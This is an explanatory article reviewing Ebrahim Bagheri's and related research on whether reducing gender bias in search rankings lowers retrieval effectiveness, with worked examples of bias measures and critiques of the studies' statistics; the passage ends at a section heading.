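# Ebrahim Bagheri on whether reducing gender bias costs retrieval effectiveness

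## How gender bias in search was measured, and why a cost was expected, before 2021

Search results can lean towards one gender even when the query has nothing to do with gender. Several researchers had argued that correcting this bias would make the results less relevant. The computer scientist Ebrahim Bagheri and four co-authors tested that view in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2021). They reported that rewriting a query could reduce the gender bias of its results with no statistically significant loss of relevance.

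Bagheri works in information retrieval, the study of search. His profile at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, also lists natural language processing and responsible AI. He is a professor and PhD program director in the Faculty of Information at the University of Toronto, according to his page there. His earlier employer, Toronto Metropolitan University, which was still called Ryerson University when the paper appeared, listed him as director of its Laboratory for Systems, Software and Semantics (LS3).

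### Scoring a ranking for relevance

The task in this work is ad hoc retrieval, in which a system takes a new query, estimates how relevant each document in a fixed collection is to it, and returns a ranked list. To evaluate the list, researchers use relevance judgements, which are records of the documents people have marked as answering each query. Documents that nobody has marked for a query normally count as irrelevant to it.

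Two scores recur, both ranging from 0 to 1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, averaged over queries. Mean average precision (MAP) is based on all the relevant documents. For each one, it uses the share of documents up to and including that rank that are relevant. It averages those shares within each query and then across queries.

Suppose a system ranks a query's two relevant documents at 1 and 3. The reciprocal rank is 1, and the average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. A second query has one relevant document, at rank 2, so both its scores are 0.5. Averaged over both queries, MRR is 0.75 and MAP is 0.67. If the document at rank 3 drops to rank 6, MAP falls to 0.58 but MRR doesn't change. A study that reports only MRR can therefore miss some of the damage from a change to the ranking.

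### Scoring a ranking for gender

Most later work adopted the measure from Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*. It uses two lists of 32 words each, one female (such as "she", "woman" and "her") and one male (such as "he", "man" and "him"). Each document gets a female magnitude and a male magnitude, which can be computed in two ways.

In the Boolean version the magnitude is 1 if any word from the list occurs in the document and 0 if none does. A document that uses "he" forty times and "she" once therefore comes out balanced. The term-frequency version adds up the logarithm of each listed word's count. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, a word that occurs once adds nothing, and a passage containing "he", "him" and "man" once each has a male magnitude of zero on the formula as written. (The logarithm of a zero count is undefined. Afzali, Velae and colleagues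 (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, spell out that the sum covers only words that occur.)

Each document's signed score is its male magnitude minus its female magnitude. Rank Bias, or RaB, is the average of these scores down to a cut-off rank. Average Rank Bias, or ARaB, is the average of the RaB values at every rank from 1 to the cut-off. Documents near the top count more in ARaB because they are included in more of these values.

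In the Boolean version, a first document containing only male words scores +1, a second containing both male and female words or neither scores 0, and a third containing only female words scores −1.

| Ranks included | Average, male document first | Average, female document first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **ARaB** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** |

RaB over all three ranks is zero in either order, while ARaB depends on which document comes first. With a cut-off of three, the top document carries 61% of the weight in ARaB and the last carries 11%.

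Rekabsaz and Schedl define the score as male minus female, so a positive value means a lean towards male words. *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which Bagheri co-wrote, prints the formula as female minus male, yet its text still describes positive values as male. Under that printed formula, the ranking with the male document first would score −0.5. Afzali and colleagues also print female minus male. The size of a score is comparable across these papers, but its sign depends on which formula the reader applies.

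Rekabsaz and Schedl point out two limits of their measure. It does not correct for a collection that already contains more male words, though this matters little when comparing rankers on the same collection. It also averages signed values over queries, so a strong male lean on one query can cancel a strong female lean on another. They also treat gender as binary, for practical reasons.

### What the first measurements found

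Rekabsaz and Schedl applied the measure to MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with question-style queries from Bing's search logs. A query about a king should return male words, so they needed queries that didn't refer to gender. They took the 3,924 test queries whose results leaned most heavily towards either gender and had three crowd workers classify each one. At least two workers agreed on 3,750 of them, of which 1,765 were non-gendered, such as "What is the meaning of resurrect". These 1,765 queries became the standard test set in the field. Because the queries were selected for lopsided results rather than at random, bias is probably milder on ordinary neutral queries.

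The study compared BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by matching words, with six neural rankers, which learn from examples what a relevant passage looks like. Two of the six were built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The scores below are for BM25 and five of the neural rankers, and are based on the top ten documents.

| Ranker | MRR | ARaB, term frequency | ARaB, Boolean |
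|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.240 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| PACRR | 0.242 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.268 | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| BERT-Base | 0.342 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| BERT-Large | 0.353 | 0.100 | 0.054 |

Every ranker favoured passages with male words. On the Boolean version of the measure, which gives more weight to higher-ranked passages, those with male words outnumbered those with female words by nearly 6 in every 100 for BERT-Base and about 3 in 100 for BM25. By the authors' count, neural rankers scored higher than BM25 in all but 4 of 96 comparisons across cut-offs and versions of the measure. Starting a ranker from pre-trained word representations, which carry associations from their training text, also tended to raise the bias. Five years later, Afzali and colleagues ran BM25 and four of the same neural designs on the 1,765 queries, and the neural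 rankers again scored higher at a cut-off of ten.

The most effective rankers in the table are among the most biased, which suggests a trade-off, but the pattern is loose. ConvKNRM comfortably beats BM25 on MRR and has a lower term-frequency bias. BERT-Large is a little more effective than BERT-Base and slightly less biased at this cut-off. Rekabsaz and Schedl remarked that bias did not fully track performance, and they named removing bias without losing effectiveness as a task for later research. Comparing different rankers can't settle whether reducing bias lowers effectiveness, because they differ in much besides their bias. Answering that requires reducing the bias of a given ranker and measuring how its effectiveness changes.

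### Stereotypes in the relevance judgements

Any answer to that depends on the relevance judgements, which may themselves be biased. In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, a paper for the European search conference ECIR, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021) looked for gender bias in MS MARCO's judgements. They trained a classifier on the queries that Rekabsaz and Schedl's crowd workers had labelled. It assigned the right gender about 86% of the time. They used it to label 51,827 more queries, then matched the 1,405 it labelled female with equal numbers of male and neutral ones. They ran the passages that people had judged relevant to these queries through LIWC, a program that scores text on psychological categories by counting words.

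Passages for female queries expressed more negative emotion overall, with more anxiety and sadness, while passages for male queries expressed more anger. Passages for male queries also dealt more with personal concerns such as work and money, and scored higher on power and achievement. Risk avoidance was higher in passages for female queries. The researchers compared each difference with the psychological literature and concluded that some reflect real differences between men and women but most are stereotypes.

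The data do not fully support that conclusion, because the female and male queries ask about different things and the study did not control for topic. "Earliest pregnancy symptoms" counts as a female query and "who was the king of ancient rome" as a male one. Even if the people judging the answers were fair, one would expect more anxiety in answers to the first and more power in answers to the second. The study also found that passages judged relevant to neutral queries, on which researchers usually measure bias, showed no affiliation with either gender.

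Still, the worry is serious, because effectiveness is scored against these same judgements. Suppose the annotators marked one passage about nurses' pay as relevant, and it calls the nurse "she". A system that reduces bias might rank an equally informative passage without pronouns first and the marked one second. Its reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.5, though the reader has lost nothing. In a case like this, the apparent loss of effectiveness comes from the judgements. Neural rankers also learn from such judgements, so they can pick up a slant in them and then score higher for it in testing.

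### The argument for a cost

The SIGIR paper cites five works, published between 2018 and 2020, for the view that less bias means less relevance. The reasoning is easiest to follow in Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. Assume that the system knows how likely each document is to be relevant, and that readers pay less attention the further down they go. Sorting by likelihood of relevance then gives the highest utility any ranking can reach, a result known as the Probability Ranking Principle. Now require the ranking to be fair as well. The fair rankings are a subset of all rankings, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole:

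max U(r) over fair rankings ≤ max U(r) over all rankings

The two sides are equal only if one of the best rankings is already fair. Otherwise they differ by what Singh and Joachims call the cost of fairness.

The size of the gap depends on the case. Their main example has six job applicants, three men and three women. The men's probabilities of suiting an employer are a few hundredths higher than the women's. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first and gives them 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. They measured utility by discounted cumulative gain, which divides each candidate's relevance by the logarithm of one plus the rank and adds up the results. Requiring equal average exposure for men and women lowered the total from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%.

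They then lowered the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03 and left the men's near 0.8. The equal-exposure rule ignores relevance, so it still interleaves the two groups, and by the same formula, utility falls by about a fifth. If every relevant document is in one group and the other group grows without limit, utility approaches zero. Rules that tie exposure to relevance reduce utility less. On a small set of news articles, one such rule changed utility very little because the ordinary ranking was already nearly fair.

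The inequality holds, but it compares optimal rankings, which real systems don't produce. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevances are known and note that in practice only estimates are available. BM25's MRR of 0.192 is far from optimal, and the inequality doesn't rule out changing such a ranker in a way that lowers bias and preserves or even improves relevance.

Gao and Shah (2019), also among the cited works, make a similar point by examining data sets in *How Fair Can We Go*. They accept that earlier studies saw relevance fall as fairness rose, but attribute this to the algorithms and data sets those studies used. They drew random sets of 30 items from collections of 100 and plotted each set's average relevance against how evenly it was split between two groups. In one collection, about 76 items were relevant and 27 belonged to the smaller group. If relevance and group are unrelated,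 about 20 of those 27 are relevant, which is more than the 15 needed for an even split, so a system can return 30 relevant items divided equally between the groups. In another collection, only 10 items belonged to the smaller group, so no set of 30 could be evenly split. They concluded that fairness "does not necessarily have a detrimental effect on relevance". This result depends on relevance and group being independent, which they admit may not hold in practice.

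The evidence from music streaming is also mixed. Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, studied the tension between recommending what listeners want and giving artists a fair chance to be heard. Gao and Shah cite this study as finding that satisfaction tends to fall as fairness increases, but its abstract reports policies that made recommendations substantially fairer to artists "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction". The literature behind the supposed trade-off therefore already left considerable doubt about how large the cost was and whether there had to be one.

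These works also have a different aim from that of Bagheri's group. They concern whether job applicants, news sources or musicians get a fair share of attention, and each item belongs to a group with a stake in the outcome. ARaB instead counts gendered words in text, so a ranking could give male and female authors equal exposure and still be full of "he", or the reverse. The inequality still holds, since a limit on ARaB is a constraint like any other, but the size of the loss in effectiveness does not carry over. It depends on whether gendered words help identify relevant documents. For a neutral query they probably mostly don't, but good passages on the meaning of "resurrect" may well mention Jesus and therefore use "he" and "him". Bigdeli and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested the trade-off empirically in information retrieval.

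## The 2021 experiment: rewriting queries to reduce gender bias

A search engine's results depend on both the query and the ranker, so a designer who wants less biased results can change either. Bigdeli and colleagues changed the query and left the ranker alone. They hypothesised that a query can be revised to return less biased results while finding relevant documents at least as well as the original. They described a method for producing such revisions and tested it on four document collections.

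### How the method works

The method adapts pseudo-relevance feedback, an established way of expanding queries. The system runs a query, assumes the top results are relevant, and adds some of their words to the query. For example, it might add "chest" and "pain" to a search for "symptoms of heart attack". Li and Mourad (2021) list several versions of the technique, including RM3, the one used here, and note that they improve on the initial results in practice.

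If the top results are full of "she" or "he", however, the expansion can add those words to a query that had nothing to do with gender. The bias-aware version therefore changes which documents supply the words:

1. BM25 retrieves a ranked list for the original query.
2. The system gives each document in the list a new score that takes its gender bias into account.
3. It keeps the ten documents with the highest new scores.
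4. RM3 picks ten expansion words from those documents.
5. The system combines them with the original query, giving half the weight to each part.
6. BM25 searches the collection again with the combined query.

The formula for the new score in step 2 is:

new score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × bias

Here a higher λ means stronger debiasing, and λ = 0 gives ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback. For example, if λ is 0.3, a document with relevance 0.9 and bias 0.8 scores 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39. A less relevant document, with relevance 0.7 and bias 0.1, scores 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46 and ranks above it.

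According to the printed formulas, a swap like this affects the later steps only if it moves a document into or out of the top ten.

To choose expansion words, the system compares how common a word is in each of the ten documents with how common it is in the whole collection. If "chest" makes up 2% of the words in one document and 0.02% of those in the collection, that document adds 0.02 × ln(100), or about 0.09, to the word's score. A word like "the", which is about equally common in both, gains almost nothing. Each word's weight in the new query is half its share of the original query plus half its estimated probability in the ten documents.

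Bigdeli and colleagues do not explain how they put relevance and bias on a common scale. BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, so a given λ is hard to interpret. They also do not specify whether "bias" in the formula is a signed score or the size of the imbalance in either direction. It is probably the size, because the usual signed score, male minus female, would make the formula favour documents full of female words, yet the gendered words that disappear from their sample queries are "she", "her", "mother", "women" and "girl".

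### Why the cost could be small

Bias affects only the words in the revised query and their weights. The second search has no penalty for bias, so a page full of "he" can still come first if it matches the revised query best. If the researchers had shown users the re-scored list from step 2 instead, a highly relevant page could have ranked lower because of its pronouns.

The original query also keeps half the weight, which limits the harm that poor expansion words can do. For many topics, more than ten documents could probably supply useful words, so replacing a few of them need not reduce effectiveness much. None of this conflicts with Singh and Joachims's inequality, which applies only to optimal rankings.

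The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They report results up to 0.5 and describe the rest as consistent. At λ = 1, relevance drops out of the new score, and the ten feedback documents are the least biased ones in the list. If effectiveness doesn't fall even then, it can't depend much on which feedback documents are chosen. That would make this method a good way to reduce bias with little loss of effectiveness, but also a lenient test of whether reducing bias conflicts with effectiveness.

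### The test collections

The queries came from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. A TREC topic consists of a query and a fuller description of what the searcher wants.

| Collection | Contents | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | News and government documents | 250 |
| Gov2 | US government websites | 150 |
| ClueWeb09 | General web pages | 200 |
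| ClueWeb12 | General web pages | 100 |

Half of the ClueWeb12 topics date from 2013. The organisers developed them from the logs of commercial search engines, according to *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues, 2014). The topics include "raspberry pi", "rules of golf" and "beef stroganoff recipe". Assessors judged pages against a fuller description of each topic, which systems did not receive at first. For "ham radio", the description was "How do you get a ham radio license?"

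The experiment mainly compared ordinary feedback with bias-aware feedback. The researchers measured effectiveness with MAP and bias with the term-frequency version of ARaB, the rank-weighted gap between male and female words, both on the top ten results. They compared the two methods topic by topic using a paired t-test at the 95% level.

### Bias fell and MAP did not change significantly

MAP showed no statistically significant change at any value of λ. Bias fell significantly on all four collections, starting from λ = 0.1.

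| Collection | ARaB, BM25 alone | ARaB, ordinary feedback | ARaB, bias-aware feedback | Reduction from ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 29.5% |
| Gov2 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 53.8% |
| ClueWeb09 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 36.4% |
| ClueWeb12 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 45.2% |

Ordinary feedback had added little bias, except on Gov2. The bias-aware version brought the bias score well below that of BM25 alone on every collection, so it did more than remove the bias that expansion had added.

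Bigdeli and colleagues also publish a graph in which bias on Gov2 "decreases" by 122%. An ordinary percentage reduction can't exceed 100% unless the score changes sign, and this one stayed positive. The graph appears to divide the drop by the new value instead of the old one. A fall from 100 to 45 is a 55% reduction, but 55 divided by 45 is 122%. The same calculation turns the 29.5% reduction on Robust04 into the 42% on the graph. Converting the graph's other figures gives the ordinary reduction at each setting:

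| λ | Robust04 | Gov2 | ClueWeb09 | ClueWeb12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 39% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 42% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 47% | 29% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 55% | 36% | 46% |

The last row agrees with the ARaB scores above, which therefore seem to come from λ = 0.5.

Bias fell for most queries in all four collections, but it rose for some. On Robust04, it fell for 78% of queries and rose for 18%. On ClueWeb09, it fell for 57%, rose for 25% and stayed the same for the rest. On the other two collections, it fell for 63% or 64% of queries and rose for between 20% and 27%.

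A method that penalises a particular bias score might lower that score without reducing bias more generally. The researchers therefore measured the results again using the male and female reference categories in LIWC, the word-counting program from their earlier study of relevance judgements. Bias by this measure fell by 24% on Robust04, 29% on Gov2, 43% on ClueWeb09 and 35% on ClueWeb12. The Boolean version of ARaB fell by 14% to 50%. All these reductions were statistically significant.

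The researchers overstate the case when they call LIWC a "completely independent" measure, because it also counts gendered words. A page without pronouns will therefore tend to look neutral on both measures. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular word list, but it can't show whether the pages' content about men and women was less stereotyped.

### How the queries changed

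Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the less biased results to less biased queries, and they counted the gendered words that each method added:

| Collection | Gendered words added by ordinary feedback | Gendered words added by bias-aware feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 65 | 49 |
| Gov2 | 16 | 5 |
| ClueWeb09 | 17 | 14 |
| ClueWeb12 | 11 | 8 |

With ten expansion words for each of 250 topics, ordinary feedback could add at most 2,500 words on Robust04, and only 65 of the words it added were gendered. Even if each of the 65 belonged to a different query, only 26% of queries would have had one, yet bias fell for 78%. On ClueWeb12, at most 11 of the 100 queries had a gendered expansion word, yet bias fell for more than 60.

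Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other words. The sample queries suggest how. For "anorexia nervosa bulimia", ordinary feedback added "she", "her", "movie" and "series" (the last two stemmed to "movi" and "seri"). The bias-aware version dropped all four and added words including "eat", "research" and "study". It had probably replaced pages about films and television with pages about research, which use fewer pronouns, and the new words would then bring up more research pages.

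This looks like an improvement in relevance too, as does the change to "weather strip", a query about sealing doors, where the method removed "girl" and "jeep" and added "seal". The method also added "japan" to the anorexia query, which was less helpful.

### A non-significant difference is not equality

The claim that effectiveness was maintained is based on the t-test, which can show that two averages differ but not that they are the same. Suppose average precision over 100 topics falls from 0.150 to 0.135, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.1 across topics. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.005. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, even though the best estimate is a 10% loss.

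To support a claim of equality, researchers can decide beforehand on the largest loss they would accept and then check that the data rule out anything worse. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, or a non-inferiority test if only losses matter. Bigdeli and colleagues did not report such a test or give confidence intervals. They show MAP only on graphs and refer readers to an online repository for the full results. They found no significant change on four collections with up to 250 topics each, which makes a large loss unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

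An average can also hide losses on individual queries. If half the topics gain 0.05 in average precision and half lose 0.05, MAP stays the same while many users get worse results. Collins-Thompson and colleagues had warned of this problem in query reformulation, and their 2013 evaluation included a task that counted losses on individual queries more heavily than gains. The baseline for that task was a pseudo-relevance feedback system with ten feedback documents, much like the one in the 2021 experiment. Bigdeli and colleagues report the change in bias for each query, but not the change in effectiveness.

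Incomplete relevance judgements may cause the measured MAP to understate the new method's real effectiveness. For the 2013 topics, assessors looked only at pages that some participating system had ranked in its top 10 or top 20, depending on the topic. A revised query could retrieve a relevant page that nobody had judged, and that page would count as irrelevant.

### When a gendered word might be useful

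Rekabsaz and Schedl had paid crowd workers to identify queries that did not refer to gender. Bigdeli and colleagues used all the TREC topics, including some about gender, such as "women in parliaments" and "women clergy" in Robust04. Good results for these queries should contain many female words, so a lower ARaB score isn't necessarily an improvement. These topics are probably too few to account for the overall reduction, but Bigdeli and colleagues did not report results without them.

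Queries that don't mention gender are harder cases when gender may still matter to the searcher. For "symptoms of heart attack", ordinary feedback added "women" and the bias-aware version removed it. Bigdeli and colleagues use this example to argue that such words "do not seem to be necessary for retrieval". Their argument has some support, since the searcher never typed "women" and a man with chest pain has no use for results that lean towards women. MAP also did not fall significantly, which suggests that gendered expansion words did little overall to help find relevant documents.

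Some searchers could still lose useful results. According to an archived US government fact sheet, *WOMEN: WARNING! It Could Be a Heart Attack!*, chest pain or discomfort is the most common symptom in both sexes, but women are somewhat more likely than men to have others, particularly shortness of breath, nausea, vomiting, and back or jaw pain. Heart Research UK's *Know the symptoms of a heart attack* adds that women are less likely than men to recognise the symptoms, which can delay treatment. Pages written for women may therefore help many people who type this query.

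The revised query also lost "chest", which has nothing to do with gender and names where the most common symptom occurs. "Chest" may have been dropped because the pages that used it most were also the more gendered ones, although the query kept "pain" and gained "pressure". The researchers don't report how the revision affected this query's average precision, so the example doesn't show whether the new results were better or worse.

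### What "orthogonality" means here

Three claims are easy to confuse in this debate. Conflict means that reducing bias lowers effectiveness. Independence, which "orthogonal" normally suggests, means that changing one has no systematic effect on the other. Cooperation means that reducing bias tends to improve effectiveness, or at least that pursuing both together can benefit each.

In the introduction, the authors use "orthogonal" to describe the supposed trade-off that they set out to challenge. They write that this perspective "identifies an orthogonal relation between fairness (reduced bias) and utility". In that sense, the paper's title refers to the conflict being tested, not to a finding that the two are independent, as it might seem. In the conclusion, the authors hope that researchers will treat fairness and utility as "two cooperating measures".

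The stated finding is only that the trade-off "does not necessarily always hold". One sound counterexample is enough to support that, and in the experiment bias fell substantially on four collections with no detectable loss of effectiveness. Subject to the doubt about small losses, this is good evidence that bias can be reduced without a noticeable loss of effectiveness. Showing that the two are independent would require evidence from other rankers and other ways of reducing bias, since a method that leaves the final scoring alone may affect effectiveness unusually little. Showing that reducing bias improves effectiveness would require a rise in effectiveness, and the study found no significant change in either direction.

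Later accounts by the same group differ in how strongly they state the result. Bigdeli's master's thesis, *Exploration and Mitigation of Stereotypical Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Systems* (2022), which Bagheri co-supervised, drops the qualification and describes bias as decreasing without reducing utility. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (2025), a survey that Bagheri co-wrote with Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, keeps the cautious version, that the trade-off "is not absolute", but also describes the 2021 experiment as a foundation for treating fairness and utility as "complementary rather than competing".

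## Neural rankers and disputed measures of bias, 2021 to 2024

The 2021 experiment rewrote queries and left the ranker unchanged. From 2021 onwards, several groups tried to debias neural rankers directly by changing their training. They reduced bias, but the losses of effectiveness were easier to see than in the query-rewriting experiment.

### Training a ranker to hide gender

Navid Rekabsaz, Simone Kopeinik and Markus Schedl presented AdvBert at the same 2021 conference as the query-rewriting paper. Its ranker, a version of BERT, turns a query and a passage into a list of numbers and computes a relevance score from them. A small second network uses the same numbers to predict whether the passage is gendered or neutral. Training adjusts the second network to make these predictions more accurate and the ranker to make them less accurate. Ideally, the numbers then carry information about relevance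 but not about gender.

AdvBert's creators reported that it made results significantly fairer and could do so without a significant loss of effectiveness. Bagheri's group disagreed in 2022, writing in *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues) that AdvBert reduces effectiveness along with bias. They tested two models that AdvBert's creators had released, using 215 MS MARCO queries on which biased results would be socially harmful. With BERT-Mini, a small version of BERT, AdvBert lowered MRR from 0.2053 to 0.1515, a loss of 26%. With the still smaller BERT-Tiny, MRR fell from 0.1750 to 0.1361, or 22%.

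Yet Bigdeli and colleagues describe the BERT-Tiny loss as not statistically significant. If a test on 215 queries can miss the loss of a fifth of MRR, AdvBert's creators could truthfully report no significant loss even if the real loss was large. They may also have set the ranker to work less strongly against the second network, since that strength is adjustable.

An outside group, Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023), found a similar loss of effectiveness in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*. They trained AdvBert using its creators' code and tested it on the same 215 queries. Its nDCG (discounted cumulative gain divided by the highest value any ordering could reach) fell from 0.26 to 0.21 on the top ten results. They also found the balance between fairness and effectiveness "highly unpredictable" as they varied AdvBert's strength.

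### Gendered passages as negative examples

Bagheri's group proposed a simpler method, which keeps the ranker's design and changes only its training examples. A neural ranker learns from passages that answer a query and from negative examples, which it should rank lower. Developers often draw the negatives at random from passages that BM25 returns but nobody has marked as relevant. Bigdeli and colleagues chose some of them for their gendered words:

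1. BM25 retrieves 1,000 unmarked passages for a training query.
2. The system sorts them by how gendered they are.
3. It takes a share λ of the 20 negative examples from the most gendered end.
4. It draws the rest at random.

Here a higher λ means stronger debiasing. At λ = 0.6, each query gets the twelve most gendered passages and eight random ones. The ranker should learn to treat gendered wording as a sign that a passage is irrelevant.

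BERT's MRR on MS MARCO's general development queries gradually fell as the researchers raised λ in steps of 0.2, and the loss became statistically significant once λ exceeded 0.6. They had expected little harm to effectiveness, partly because random sampling might have picked the same gendered passages anyway. That argument is weak, since 20 random draws from 1,000 passages have practically no chance of producing the 20 most gendered ones.

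They therefore chose 0.6. With this setting, MRR on the development queries fell by 2.8% for BERT. It fell by 3.4% for DistilRoBERTa and rose by 0.6% for ELECTRA, two other pre-trained language models. The next table gives the results on the two query sets that researchers use to measure bias. NFaiRR is a fairness score, and higher values mean less gendered results.

| Ranker | Queries | MRR, random negatives | MRR, gendered negatives | Change in MRR | NFaiRR, before and after |
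|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,765 | 0.3494 | 0.3266 | −6.5% | 0.776 to 0.867 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1,765 | 0.3382 | 0.3152 | −6.8% | 0.781 to 0.881 |
| ELECTRA | 1,765 | 0.3265 | 0.3018 | −7.6% | 0.781 to 0.877 |
| BERT | 215 | 0.2229 | 0.2265 | +1.6% | 0.878 to 0.955 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 215 | 0.2198 | 0.2135 | −2.9% | 0.880 to 0.958 |
| ELECTRA | 215 | 0.2296 | 0.2081 | −9.4% | 0.886 to 0.957 |

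On the 215 queries, BERT-Mini had an MRR of 0.2000 with gendered negatives and 0.1515 with AdvBert. Its NFaiRR was also higher with gendered negatives.

The researchers' description of effectiveness as "comparable" to that of the original rankers is harder to accept. On the 1,765 neutral queries, all three rankers lost between 6% and 8% of their MRR. For BERT, that is about as much as would be lost by switching to untreated ELECTRA. Some developers may accept this loss in exchange for a large reduction in bias.

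Bigdeli and colleagues write that these reductions in bias came without a significant loss of effectiveness, but they do not report test results for the 1,765 queries. With that many queries, a paired t-test would fail to detect BERT's drop of 0.023 only if the changes in reciprocal rank had a standard deviation of at least about 0.49. Roughly a quarter of the queries would have to switch between having a relevant passage in first place and having none in the top ten. Two versions of the same ranker are unlikely to differ that much, so the loss was probably statistically significant.

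BERT and DistilRoBERTa lost about twice as much effectiveness on the neutral queries as on the general ones. Rekabsaz and Schedl had chosen the neutral queries from those with the most lopsided results, so good answers to them may contain unusually many gendered words. A ranker that has learned to score passages with such words lower would then demote some of those answers. Like the stereotypes in the relevance judgements, equally good passages that nobody marked as relevant may account for part of the measured loss.

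### Strong penalties and near ties

Sundararaman and Subramanian (2022), in *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, report a much sharper conflict between reducing gender bias and retrieval effectiveness. They used Grep-BiasIR, a small dataset with male, female and neutral versions of each document. Their model had to judge whether a document was relevant to a query, so guessing would be right about half the time. To reduce bias, they penalised the model for giving different relevance scores to documents of different genders.

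A strong penalty brought the gender bias close to zero but caused a "severe degradation" of retrieval. The researchers settled for a weaker penalty that would limit the loss in effectiveness to between 2% and 5%. Without a penalty, the shares of correctly retrieved documents whose male and female versions scored highest differed by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The weaker penalty cut this difference to 5.7 points.

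The 2% to 5% range covers only topics the model was not trained on. On the topic it was trained on, accuracy averaged 92% before the treatment and 76% after, according to the study's tables.

The severe damage may have come from the design of the penalty. As Sundararaman and Subramanian describe it, the penalty applies to pairs of documents of different genders, even if they aren't versions of the same document. A relevant document about a man and an irrelevant one about a woman should receive very different scores, but the penalty pulls them together. If it is strong enough, all the scores converge and the model can no longer rank documents by relevance. A penalty that compared only versions of the same document would not have this problem, so the experiment doesn't show that removing gender bias must ruin retrieval.

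Heuss and colleagues kept the loss in retrieval effectiveness small by adjusting relevance scores where they were uncertain. Their method, PUFR, estimates the uncertainty of each score, then raises the scores of neutral passages and lowers those of gendered ones by a chosen number of standard deviations, without changing the order within either group.

Suppose a gendered passage scores 5.0 and a neutral one 4.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Lowering the gendered passage's score and raising the neutral one's by one standard deviation gives 4.8 and 5.0, so the neutral passage ranks first. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the scores become 4.95 and 4.85 and the order stays the same.

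On the 215 queries, PUFR raised NFaiRR from 0.858 to 0.938 while nDCG on the top ten fell from 0.26 to 0.25. A stronger setting raised NFaiRR to 0.970 but lowered nDCG to 0.23. The first gain in fairness therefore reduced nDCG less than the second, smaller gain did. A real ranker gives many passages nearly equal scores, and swapping two of these lowers nDCG little on average. Once those swaps run out, further gains in fairness require demoting passages with clearly higher scores, which are more likely to be relevant.

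### What NFaiRR counts as fair

Most of these results depend on NFaiRR, short for normalised fairness of retrieval results, which AdvBert's creators introduced. It gives each passage a neutrality score:

neutrality = 1 − |m − ½| − |f − ½|

Here m and f are the male and female shares of the passage's gendered words. A passage with three male words and one female word scores 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. One with only male words scores 0, and one with equal numbers of male and female words scores 1. A passage also scores 1 if its number of gendered words doesn't exceed a set threshold.

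NFaiRR then divides each passage's neutrality by the logarithm of one plus its rank and adds up the results. It divides this total by the highest total that the passages in a reference set could produce. Researchers have applied these steps differently, so NFaiRR scores from different studies are not always comparable. Heuss and colleagues print a formula that divides by the rank itself, and they take their reference set from the candidates for each query. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, use the logarithm and take the whole collection as the reference set.

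Abolghasemi and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. NFaiRR scores each passage separately, so a passage about women can't balance one about men. In their example, a search for "who is the best football player", NFaiRR is zero if each result mentions only men or only women, even if the list as a whole represents both fairly.

They propose another measure, TExFAIR, which looks at the whole list:

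1. For each passage, it calculates what share of the words are male and what share are female.
2. It gives more weight to passages near the top and adds up the shares for each gender.
3. It measures how far the resulting split is from half and half.
4. It reduces this imbalance in proportion to how many passages have no gendered words, again counting higher ranks more.
5. It subtracts the result from 1, so that higher scores are fairer.

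The differences are easiest to see on simple lists of ten passages. The table assumes that all passages are equally long and contain the same number of gendered words. It uses the Boolean version of ARaB, which subtracts the female score from the male score, so 0 means no lean toward either gender.

| List | ARaB | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only male words in every passage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
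| All-male and all-female passages in turn, male first | 0.18 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Equal numbers of male and female words in every passage | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The better assessment of the alternating list depends on how many results people read. Someone who reads several results about footballers sees both men and women, which supports TExFAIR, but the balance further down makes no difference to someone who reads only the first result, which is about a man.

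### How far the measures agree

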